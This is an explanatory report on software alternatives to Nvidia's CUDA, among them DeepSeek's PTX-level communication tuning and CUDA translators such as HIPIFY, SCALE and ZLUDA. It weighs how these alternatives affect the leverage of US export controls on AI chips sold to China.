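# Software alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA and what they do to the leverage of chip export controls

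## CUDA, the chip export controls and the leverage they are meant to give

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its graphics processing units (GPUs). It consists of a language based on C++, a compiler, a large collection of libraries and tools, and it runs only on Nvidia's chips. Most AI software depends on it, because training and running a neural network consist largely of multiplying big matrices, which GPUs do far faster than ordinary processors. Chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI are called accelerators, and they include Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

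Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators companies may sell to China. The restrictions apply mainly to hardware, but part of their expected effect comes from software, because a Chinese developer who loses access to Nvidia's chips also loses CUDA, the platform existing code depends on. Alternatives to CUDA can therefore affect what the restrictions achieve. How much depends on which layer of the software they replace and what the US government wants from the restrictions.

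### From a line of Python to the chip

Suppose a researcher wants to multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies bought from 2022 on. In PyTorch, the open-source framework most researchers use to write models, this takes one line of Python. That line sets off roughly 1.1 trillion operations, because the product has 67 million entries and each needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions.

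PyTorch first checks where the matrices are stored. If they are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, it passes the job to its CUDA back end, which turns operations into kernels for that kind of chip. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on an accelerator. For a plain matrix multiplication, the back end calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, which picks one of its many ready-made kernels to suit the size of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model. For other operations it uses other libraries, such as cuDNN for neural network routines like convolutions and NCCL for moving data between GPUs that share a job.

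The libraries do not cover every operation, so a team that invents a new one may have to write its own kernel in CUDA C++ and decide how to divide the work. A common plan for the multiplication above splits the product into 4,096 tiles of 128 by 128 entries. Each of the H100's 132 processing units takes a tile, copies the strips of input it needs into its own small, fast memory, and feeds them to circuits that multiply small matrices. If each unit handles one tile at a time, the first 31 rounds finish 4,092 tiles, and the 32nd handles the last four while 128 units are idle. This wastes about 3 percent of the chip's time. A chip with a different number of units or a smaller fast memory needs a different plan, so a kernel tuned for one accelerator often runs poorly on another.

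Nvidia's compiler turns the C++ into PTX, a low-level instruction set that no physical chip executes. An assembler then translates PTX into the machine code of a particular generation of GPU. This extra step lets Nvidia change its machine code with each generation while old programs still work. Finally, the driver loads the machine code onto the GPU, reserves memory and puts the kernel in the queue. At the H100's peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the whole multiplication would take 1.1 milliseconds.

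Nvidia keeps only some of these layers closed. It publishes the source code of NCCL and part of its Linux driver, and it documents CUDA C++ and PTX well enough for outsiders to write compilers that produce PTX. These open parts are also designed for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia withholds the source code of cuBLAS, the core of cuDNN, the assembler and the rest of the driver, and it publishes little about the machine code.

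### How the lock-in arose

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier once code, skills and tools have grown up around its product. CUDA's lock-in took nearly two decades to build. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, traces it to a problem Nvidia faced at the 2007 launch: developers would not write for hardware nobody had, and customers would not buy hardware without software. Nvidia started with the gaming cards people already owned. It made CUDA free but kept the code closed, set up a developer conference, and worked directly with scientists to move their algorithms onto GPUs. In 2012 researchers used CUDA and Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and Nvidia went on to add libraries such as cuDNN for the people who followed.

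Many of those people never write CUDA code but still depend on it, because PyTorch's developers test and tune new features on Nvidia's chips first, and the standard installation sets PyTorch up for an Nvidia GPU. McMahon argues that a developer who leaves CUDA usually has to rewrite large portions of code, use less mature libraries where replacements exist, and give up a large community that answers questions.

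How hard it is to switch from CUDA depends a good deal on the customer. A company whose model uses only standard PyTorch operations can in principle move to another back end, and the main drawbacks are lost speed and new bugs. A laboratory with hundreds of hand-written kernels has to rewrite and retune each one, and its engineers, who trained on Nvidia's tools, have to use unfamiliar profilers and debuggers. Reliability also matters. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training, it found no Nvidia-specific software bugs and hardly needed the one support engineer Nvidia had assigned.

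Software is only one of the reasons to buy from Nvidia. McMahon, borrowing from the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, compares the company to a three-headed hydra, the heads being its software, its chips and the networking that joins them. A rival that matched CUDA would still have to match the chips and the networking.

### What decides how much useful work a chip does

A chip's peak rate tells a buyer little until software and memory come into the picture. The usual yardstick is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak arithmetic that goes into the useful computation of a model. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word, so that

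MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip).

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s at a million tokens per second uses 420 quadrillion operations per second out of a possible 1,013 quadrillion, a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 41 percent. Software that raised the MFU to 50 percent would increase training speed as much as buying a fifth more chips.

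The speed of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, often limits a chip more than its arithmetic speed does. When a chatbot writes an answer for a single user, it multiplies each matrix of parameters by one column of numbers at a time. For a matrix of the size used above, the H100 needs 40 microseconds to read the 134 megabytes of parameters from HBM and about 0.14 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them.

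The interconnect, meaning the links between accelerators, matters once chips share a job. Suppose eight H100s split the original multiplication so that each computes a partial version of the whole product, and the chips must then add the eight versions together. The arithmetic takes each chip 0.14 milliseconds. Each chip must also send about 235 megabytes if the chips use the usual method, in which data travels around a ring. Sending that much takes half a millisecond over the H100's links and 1.2 milliseconds over those of the H800, a version that Nvidia made for China. Programmers work hard to split jobs in ways that avoid such exchanges, or to run them at the same time as other computation.

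Training sets a model's parameters and can require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks. Inference runs the finished model, often on a single server, and a company can add more servers that hardly communicate with each other. Inference is therefore easier to move to an unfamiliar chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and McMahon cites reports that it then ran a distilled version, a smaller model that imitates R1, on Huawei's Ascend.

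### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license for chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score, now known as total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second.

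The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the October 2022 rule's condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. A second test, TPP divided by the chip's area, covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below that at 2,368.

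In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own, with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack. Every type then in production exceeded that threshold. The rule was aimed at Chinese chipmakers that need HBM for domestic accelerators.

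Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. The bureau now reviews applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and applicants must list certain remote users, including Chinese ones. Tang and Tran point out in *A Changing Export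 Control Landscape* (2026) that sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets Washington collect a 25 percent tariff.

The ratings show how closely products and thresholds followed each other.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 600 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | Made to fit the 2022 rule; controlled since October 2023 |
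| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Made to fit the 2023 rule; halted April 2025, reversed three months later |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 896 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic throughput but more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it suits inference much better than its total processing performance (TPP) suggests.

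US approval of AI chip sales to China has not ensured delivery. The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A Commerce official testified in July that "very few" had shipped, and several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its Hopper-series chips, which include the H200, to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Sales had reached $2.4 billion before the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

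Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed in 2026. In guidance of May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license for advanced chips meant for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires licenses for exports to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to such companies. It adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that the government never enforced. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the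 restricted companies can use at most 12 million TPP per data center or linked group of data centers, unless the bureau approves more. That equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Congress, however, was moving toward tighter controls. By December 9, the House's final version of the annual defense bill contained three export-control bills, though Congress had not yet passed the package (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For now, exporters may still apply to sell H200s to China, but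 Nvidia is not shipping them, and Blackwell chips remain off limits.

### Two kinds of leverage

Supporters of these policies claim that they provide two kinds of leverage. The first is over quantity, since the controls limit how much computing power a rival has. The second comes from dependence, since the rival goes on relying on a supplier that Washington can direct. Official texts contain both. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains its conditions partly as a way to keep a buyer country's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, which concerns quantity. The bureau's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also refers to promoting American technology around the world, which concerns dependence. Tang and Tran find the aim unresolved. They ask whether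 Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions of its development, and they describe continued Chinese use of American-designed chips as the ostensible long-term goal of the H200 sales.

A simple product makes leverage over quantity concrete:

useful computation = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time.

Export rules limit the number of chips and their peak computing rate, but they do not determine utilization, the share of that peak rate actually used. Software affects utilization, which is measured for models as model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

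Leverage through dependence comes mostly from control over future supply. Chips already in a Chinese data center keep running, and Tang and Tran stress how hard it is for American officials to audit their use. Nvidia has software that can tell which country some of its newest chips are in, but the company says it cannot switch them off. The United States can, however, refuse the next shipment or attach conditions to it. This threat is effective only if the customer has no good substitute and rewriting its code would be expensive. Beijing also affects this leverage because it can limit how many foreign chips Chinese companies buy.

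The two aims conflict because each H200 sold to China adds both to Chinese computing power and to the stock of Chinese code that relies on CUDA.

Programming below CUDA, in PTX, can help a company make fuller use of the Nvidia chips it already has, which weakens the leverage gained by limiting how many chips it can buy. It does not reduce the company's dependence on Nvidia and may deepen it, because PTX is written for Nvidia hardware.

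Translating CUDA programs for other chips reduces dependence by making existing code easier to move. Frameworks and kernel languages that support several kinds of chip do the same for new code. A kernel language, such as Triton, is a higher-level language for writing kernels, and its compiler can target more than one kind of accelerator. Both approaches can also affect quantity if a company owns accelerators that it cannot use well for lack of software, since a chip without working software has zero utilization, whatever its peak rate.

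AI systems that write kernels could affect both kinds of leverage. Companies can use them to tune code, which raises the utilization of whatever chips they have, including Nvidia's, and to port code away from CUDA with less effort.

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA for its Ascend chips, reduces dependence on Nvidia more than the other alternatives do, because a customer who adopts it replaces both Nvidia's software and its chips. How much computing power this provides depends on how well CANN uses each Ascend chip and how many of those chips Huawei can make. Huawei's output depends partly on its supply of memory, which the December 2024 rule restricts.

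## Programming below CUDA to get more from restricted Nvidia chips

The H800's slow links slow training only when a GPU has to wait for data. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in December 2024, on H800s and found ways to keep them computing while data moved. It wrote some of the code in PTX, the instruction set beneath CUDA C++, and press reports concluded that the company had bypassed Nvidia's software.

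### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Most of its 61 layers contain 256 experts, from which the model picks eight for each token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out earlier research and trial runs.

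An MoE model reduces arithmetic but adds communication between GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to the GPUs that held its experts (the dispatch step) and the results had to come back (the combine step). Data moved within a server over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink speed as 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, with about 160 usable. Data moved between servers over InfiniBand, a data-center network, at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. Communication took about as long as computation, so a GPU that did one after the other would have left its arithmetic units idle about half the time.

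DeepSeek reduced the traffic by changing the model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. A GPU sends the token over InfiniBand once to each of those servers, where another GPU forwards it to the experts over NVLink. Without this limit, a token with experts on eight servers would need eight InfiniBand transfers.

DeepSeek then overlapped most of the remaining traffic with computation, using a schedule it calls DualPipe. DualPipe pairs one batch of tokens on the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, with another on the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. The GPU computes on one batch while data for the other are in transit.

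Moving data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek assigned 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to communication and divided them into ten channels. In each channel, separate groups of threads send data over InfiniBand, forward it to NVLink and receive it. Those 20 units share a cache with the 112 that do the arithmetic, so heavy traffic can slow the computation. To reduce this interference, DeepSeek used custom PTX instructions and tuned the size of the pieces of data it sent. It describes the benefit without giving figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of V3's efficiency came from PTX and how much from the routing limit and the schedule.

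Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 43.7 percent. Their count includes attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another; the simpler formula in the previous section omits it and gives about 35 percent. Both percentages are relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, although V3 did most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast. DeepSeek made good use of a restricted chip but left much of its theoretical capacity unused.

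### Why this did not bypass CUDA

López wrote in *The Secret to DeepSeek’s Extreme Efficiency Is Out* that DeepSeek had bypassed Nvidia's CUDA standard. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Nvidia's PTX*, went further and called DeepSeek's use of 20 processing units for communication "actually impossible to do in CUDA."

Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that PTX has been part of CUDA from the beginning. Nvidia's tools compile it only for Nvidia GPUs. Developers can insert PTX instructions in a C++ program, and CUDA includes functions for doing so. Nvidia advises most developers against writing PTX by hand but accepts that it can be worthwhile in loops that run billions of times. V3's communication code is an example.

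Thompson was also wrong about the processing units. In Zhao, Zhou and colleagues' *DeepEP* (2025), the communication library DeepSeek published after V3, a programmer sets the number of units used for communication with one line of Python. Nvidia later wrote a similar library, Hybrid-EP, in CUDA C. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* explains that each block of threads occupies one processing unit, so the number of blocks determines how much of the chip handles communication.

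DeepSeek's PTX code ties the company more closely to Nvidia, and sometimes to one generation of Nvidia chips. One instruction in *DeepEP* reads memory through a cache that the hardware does not keep up to date. Nvidia intends the instruction for data that stay constant while a kernel runs, but DeepSeek also uses it on data that can change, because reading this way is much faster. The results were correct in tests on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, though DeepSeek's engineers can only guess why. They added a switch to turn the instruction off in case the kernels fail on other chips.

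The second version of *DeepEP* relies on NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. For training like V3's, it needs four to six processing units, down from 24 in the first public version, and performs as well or better. On an H800, that leaves 126 to 128 units for arithmetic instead of 108, an increase of at least 17 percent. DeepSeek got this gain from chips it already had, but it now depends on one more piece of Nvidia software.

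Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 4* argues that PTX locks code to Nvidia even more than CUDA does. Modular sells a competing platform, so it has an interest in this argument, but the instruction above supports the claim. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Could Use Domestic Chinese Chips After Learning From NVIDIA’s GPUs* argues the opposite, that DeepSeek's expertise in PTX could help it move to Chinese hardware. The engineers' skills could plausibly transfer, since they have learned to plan data movement in detail, but they would have to rewrite the code.

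### When computation can hide communication

DeepSeek derived a general condition for hiding communication in its report on V4, the 2026 successor to V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses four quantities:

- C is the chip's peak rate of computation, in operations (FLOPs) per second.
- B is the bandwidth of its interconnect, in bytes per second.
- V_comp is the number of operations a piece of work requires.
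- V_comm is the number of bytes the chip must exchange for it.

The computation takes V_comp / C seconds and the communication V_comm / B seconds. If the two run at the same time, communication adds no delay as long as it finishes no later than the computation:

V_comm / B ≤ V_comp / C, which rearranges to C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm.

For V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, DeepSeek applies this to one token and one expert. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, 7,168 in V4-Pro, and d the expert's inner width, 3,072. An expert consists of three matrices of h by d numbers. Multiplying a token by each of them takes 2hd operations, so V_comp is 6hd, about 132 million operations. The token travels to the expert in 8-bit numbers, at one byte each, and the result returns in 16-bit numbers, at two bytes each. V_comm is therefore 3h, or 21,504 bytes, and

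V_comp / V_comm = 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte.

Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can therefore hide the traffic for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The token length h cancels out, so the limit depends only on the expert's width. V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, so its limit is 4,096. A developer with slow links can make communication easier to hide by choosing fewer, wider experts, though this may affect the model's quality.

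The H800 meets V4-Pro's limit in some conditions but not others. The table uses bandwidths of 160 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 50 for InfiniBand.

| Rate of computation on an H800 (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth needed (GB/s) | C / B over NVLink | C / B over InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 (8-bit peak) | 322 | 12,400 | 39,600 |
| 989 (16-bit peak) | 161 | 6,180 | 19,800 |
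| 432 (average in V3's training) | 70 | 2,700 | 8,640 |

The H800 can hide its NVLink traffic behind the experts' arithmetic as long as that arithmetic runs at no more than 983 trillion operations per second, about half of the chip's 8-bit peak. An H100, with 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, can hide the traffic even at its full 8-bit peak, where its ratio of 4,400 operations per byte is still below the limit. The NVLink cap therefore matters only when the software is efficient enough to push the H800 past half of its 8-bit peak.

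Over InfiniBand, the H800 misses the limit at all three rates. Even the lowest rate, 432 trillion, is a lenient test, because it is an average over the whole training run and the experts' multiplications run faster. A developer can get around the problem as V3 does, by making at most four InfiniBand transfers for eight experts. This doubles the work per byte from 4,096 to 8,192 operations, close to the 8,640 in the table. The backward pass does about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass for about the same traffic, so the figure for both passes together is roughly 12,300. The H800 was also not handicapped relative to the H100 over InfiniBand, since servers with H100s used network cards of the same speed in Nvidia's tests of Hybrid-EP.

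The inequality assumes that tokens arrive in large batches and spread evenly over the experts, that the links run at full speed, and that arithmetic limits the computation. When a model writes answers, each expert often handles few tokens, and memory speed is the limit instead. Small messages add delays that bandwidth does not account for. Kernels running side by side compete for processing units and bandwidth, as NVIDIA's *MoE Communication Overlap* warns, so the gain from running them together depends on the workload.

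Hiding communication also cannot make an answer appear faster than the data can travel. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text for a single user if data transfer were the only limit. With 32 tokens on each GPU and a network running at 50 gigabytes per second, one exchange takes 121 microseconds. Each of the 61 layers needs two such periods, for a total of 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical ceilings, but the 18-fold gap comes from link speed alone, so scheduling does not remove it. The gap matters most for models that reason at length before they answer.

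On a badly designed network, communication can take far longer than the computation meant to hide it. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports simulations of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, in 192 configurations. On average, communication took 0.526 seconds out of a total of 0.551. Perfect overlap could have saved only the 0.024 seconds spent on computation, or 4 percent of the total. When DeepSeek profiled its own system, however, communication in an MoE layer took less time than computation. The simulated averages include poor combinations of network layout and traffic control that a careful operator would avoid, so they are better evidence of how much a bad network slows a model than of how DeepSeek's network performs.

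### What DeepSeek measured on Nvidia and Ascend chips

For V4, DeepSeek built the overlap of communication and computation into a single kernel. An MoE layer has four main stages: dispatch, two rounds of matrix multiplication, and combine. The kernel divides the experts into small groups, called waves. It starts computing on a wave as soon as that wave's tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens are still in transit and results from earlier waves are being sent back. DualPipe needs a second batch of tokens to work on during transfers, but this kernel can overlap the two within one layer.

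DeepSeek tested the scheme on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. Compared with strong baselines that used separate kernels, it ran ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. The speedup reached 1.96 times in work where delays matter most, such as generating practice answers for reinforcement learning. Overlapping two tasks that would otherwise run one after the other can at most double the speed, so 1.96 is close to the most that overlap alone could achieve. DeepSeek gives one range for both platforms, so the gain on Ascend alone is unclear. The figures are for inference and do not carry over directly to training.

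The Ascend test suggests that the method can move between chips, but DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of the code, MegaMoE. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, has its own version, which works on up to eight chips in one server, and AMD offers a fused MoE layer for training. DeepSeek has kept using MegaMoE in newer models, including *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

### What a cap on link speed can achieve

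Overlapping data transfers with computation undermines a restriction like the October 2022 rule, which a chip could satisfy with slow links alone. Suppose a layer needs 10 milliseconds of computation on either an H100 or an H800, plus NVLink transfers that take 4 milliseconds on the H100 and 9 on the H800. Without overlap, the layer takes 14 milliseconds on the H100 and 19 on the H800, so the H800 runs at 74 percent of the H100's speed. With perfect overlap, the layer takes 10 milliseconds on both, so the software speeds up both chips but helps the H800 more.

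To work around the cap, DeepSeek still had to give up 15 percent of each chip's processing units to communication, restrict which experts a token could use and spend scarce engineering time. It also trained V3 without tensor parallelism, the common practice of splitting individual matrices among GPUs, because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. A company training a different kind of model might not have been able to work around the cap with so few sacrifices.

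A cap on arithmetic is harder to get around. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the 2023 rule, has an 8-bit peak of only 296 trillion operations per second. Even over a network that carries 50 gigabytes per second, its ratio is 5,920 operations per byte, just under V4-Pro's limit. Communication is therefore easy to hide, but software cannot push the chip past its low peak.

The same techniques also help companies that can buy any chip they like. American companies have since adopted DeepSeek's level of optimization on much better hardware, although Thompson had thought it "only makes sense if you are using H800s." With Hybrid-EP, Nvidia raised throughput in training V3 on its Grace Blackwell systems from 829 to 943 trillion operations per second per GPU, a gain of 14 percent over DeepEP. The higher figure is more than twice what DeepSeek got from each H800. Cursor, an American maker of coding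 tools, wrote a kernel that combines all MoE communication and computation for training on GB300 systems, where 72 GPUs share one NVLink network. By publishing its code, DeepSeek also helped its competitors, so it gained less of an advantage over them than its speedups suggest.

Software also could not give DeepSeek more chips. Zhao and colleagues designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs but deployed just over 2,000, a shortfall they attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints."

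## Translating CUDA programs for other chips

DeepSeek's hand-written PTX works only on Nvidia's chips. A company that wants to run existing CUDA code on another maker's chips can rewrite it by hand or use a translator. Some translators rewrite the source code, some compile unchanged source for a different chip, and some convert a compiled program while it runs.

### One kernel, translated three ways

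*Quick start*, the manual for ZLUDA, one of these translators, contains a program that adds two numbers on a GPU. The kernel does this in a single line, `*out = a + b`. The rest runs on the CPU. It reserves GPU memory with `cudaMallocManaged`, launches the kernel with the numbers 1 and 2, waits for the GPU to finish, prints the answer and frees the memory.

AMD's HIPIFY translates CUDA source code into HIP, a language AMD modeled so closely on CUDA C++ that much of the conversion is renaming. For example, cudaMallocManaged becomes hipMallocManaged and cudaFree becomes hipFree, while the kernel stays the same. A compiler in ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, then produces machine code for AMD's GPUs. Intel's SYCLomatic converts CUDA to SYCL, an open standard that looks less like CUDA, so the tool also has to restructure how the program launches the kernel. The Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads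 offers MUSIFY, which converts CUDA code for the company's own platform, MUSA. A developer who uses any of these tools and still wants to support Nvidia's chips usually has to maintain two versions of the program.

SCALE, a compiler from the London startup Spectral Compute, avoids the need for a second version of the code. The developer compiles the same file with SCALE's replacement for nvcc, Nvidia's compiler, and gets AMD machine code. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* (Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, describes the method. SCALE turns the C++, and any PTX inside it, into an intermediate form that an existing compiler back end can translate for AMD chips. Spectral Compute also wrote its own versions of functions such as cudaMallocManaged, and these versions control AMD's hardware directly.

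ZLUDA runs CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without needing their source code. Nvidia's compiler translates a program's GPU code into PTX, an intermediate language in which adding two integers is one instruction, add.s32, and stores the PTX inside the finished program. Normally the program passes this PTX to Nvidia's driver. ZLUDA replaces the driver's library with its own, which compiles the PTX for an AMD GPU and runs the result. ZLUDA cannot translate a program if the developer ships only machine code for particular Nvidia GPUs.

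ZLUDA could not yet run even this program when its developer wrote the example. A log of the program's calls includes several to functions that Nvidia does not document publicly. Anyone who replaces the driver has to work out what such functions do.

### What does not carry over

Addition is easy to translate because every GPU can add. AI kernels depend on features that differ from one maker to another.

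Programmers often insert PTX in CUDA code to use features that C++ does not offer, as DeepSeek did. According to Pavlidakis and colleagues, neither HIP nor SYCL accepts these insertions, so a developer who uses HIPIFY or SYCLomatic has to replace them by hand. SCALE translates many of them. For example, it turns one Nvidia instruction that applies a logical formula to three inputs into two AMD instructions, according to Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026).

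Some instructions depend on how the chip groups its threads. GPUs run threads in fixed-size groups, which Nvidia calls warps, and threads in the same group can exchange values directly. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads, while AMD's data-center chips use 64. Suppose 64 threads each hold the number 1, and a kernel adds these numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Five rounds are enough for a group of 32. On an Nvidia chip, this gives one sum of 32 in each of two groups, and the kernel adds the two to get 64. On an AMD chip, five rounds also leave two sums of 32, but both are in the same group. A kernel that collects one sum per group returns 32 without an error message.

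SCALE can treat each group of 64 threads as two groups of 32, or use the full group and warn about code that assumes 32. Spectral Compute's *Inline PTX support* describes most projects as unaffected. ZLUDA avoids the problem by supporting only recent desktop and integrated AMD GPUs, so it cannot be used in data centers.

Matrix instructions are a bigger obstacle for AI. Nvidia's matrix circuits multiply small matrices of set shapes, and each thread has to hold particular entries. AMD's circuits use different shapes and arrangements. Spectral Compute's slides show an example, presented as a goal, that turns one Nvidia matrix instruction into at least eight AMD ones, plus others to rearrange and convert the data. When SCALE first supported these instructions, it emulated them in software, which can produce the right answer but probably loses much of the matrix circuits' speed.

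Nvidia's closed libraries also don't carry over to other chips, so translators replace calls to them with calls to equivalent libraries. When a program running under SCALE or ZLUDA calls cuBLAS for a matrix multiplication, AMD's rocBLAS performs it instead. The speed of that multiplication then depends on how well AMD tuned rocBLAS.

CUDA is hard to translate partly because the language has no formal specification, and developers treat whatever Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, accepts as correct. Spectral Compute found that nvcc accepts code that sets a starting value for a variable in a chip's fast shared memory, then silently discards the value. A replacement compiler has to reproduce such oddities or reject programs that work on Nvidia's chips.

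Tuning is the hardest part of a CUDA program to transfer. SCALE can choose better instructions for some operations. For example, when threads exchange values, AMD's chips can use a slow route that handles any pattern or direct wiring that handles certain patterns with almost no overhead. SCALE detects when the direct wiring can be used. But the translated kernel still divides its work into the tiles its author chose for an Nvidia chip.

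### From running to running fast

Spectral Compute has made rapid progress in getting CUDA programs to run under SCALE. In early 2025, SCALE covered 47 percent of the functions in CUDA's runtime interface, which most programs use, and 22 percent of those in the lower-level driver interface. By April 2026, it covered 90 percent of the runtime interface and 70 percent of the driver interface. The 2025 version could already run 13 software packages because most programs use only a small part of CUDA. Spectral Compute lists 15 open-source projects that run under SCALE and says only seven of them have HIP versions, but the company chose the projects and has an interest in the comparison because SCALE competes with HIPIFY.

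The evidence on speed is weaker. In the 2025 tests, SCALE roughly matched AMD's own tools on Rodinia, a set of small scientific benchmarks, but was slower on the password-cracking program hashcat and on llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. In May 2026 the company measured newer versions on AMD's MI300X and reported in *A better CUDA toolchain* that SCALE was faster than HIP on 10 of 14 Rodinia tests. The average speedup was 6.19 times and the largest was 33.8 times. If the average is an ordinary mean, the test with the largest speedup accounts for almost 40 percent of it, so 10 wins out of 14 is a fairer summary. Rodinia results are also weak evidence of how fast SCALE runs language models.

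ZLUDA's developer reports that llama.cpp runs at native speed, provided the user compiles it to send matrix multiplications to cuBLAS. ZLUDA passes those calls to AMD's library, so AMD's tuned kernels do the multiplications. The developer warns that the program may run more slowly without this setting.

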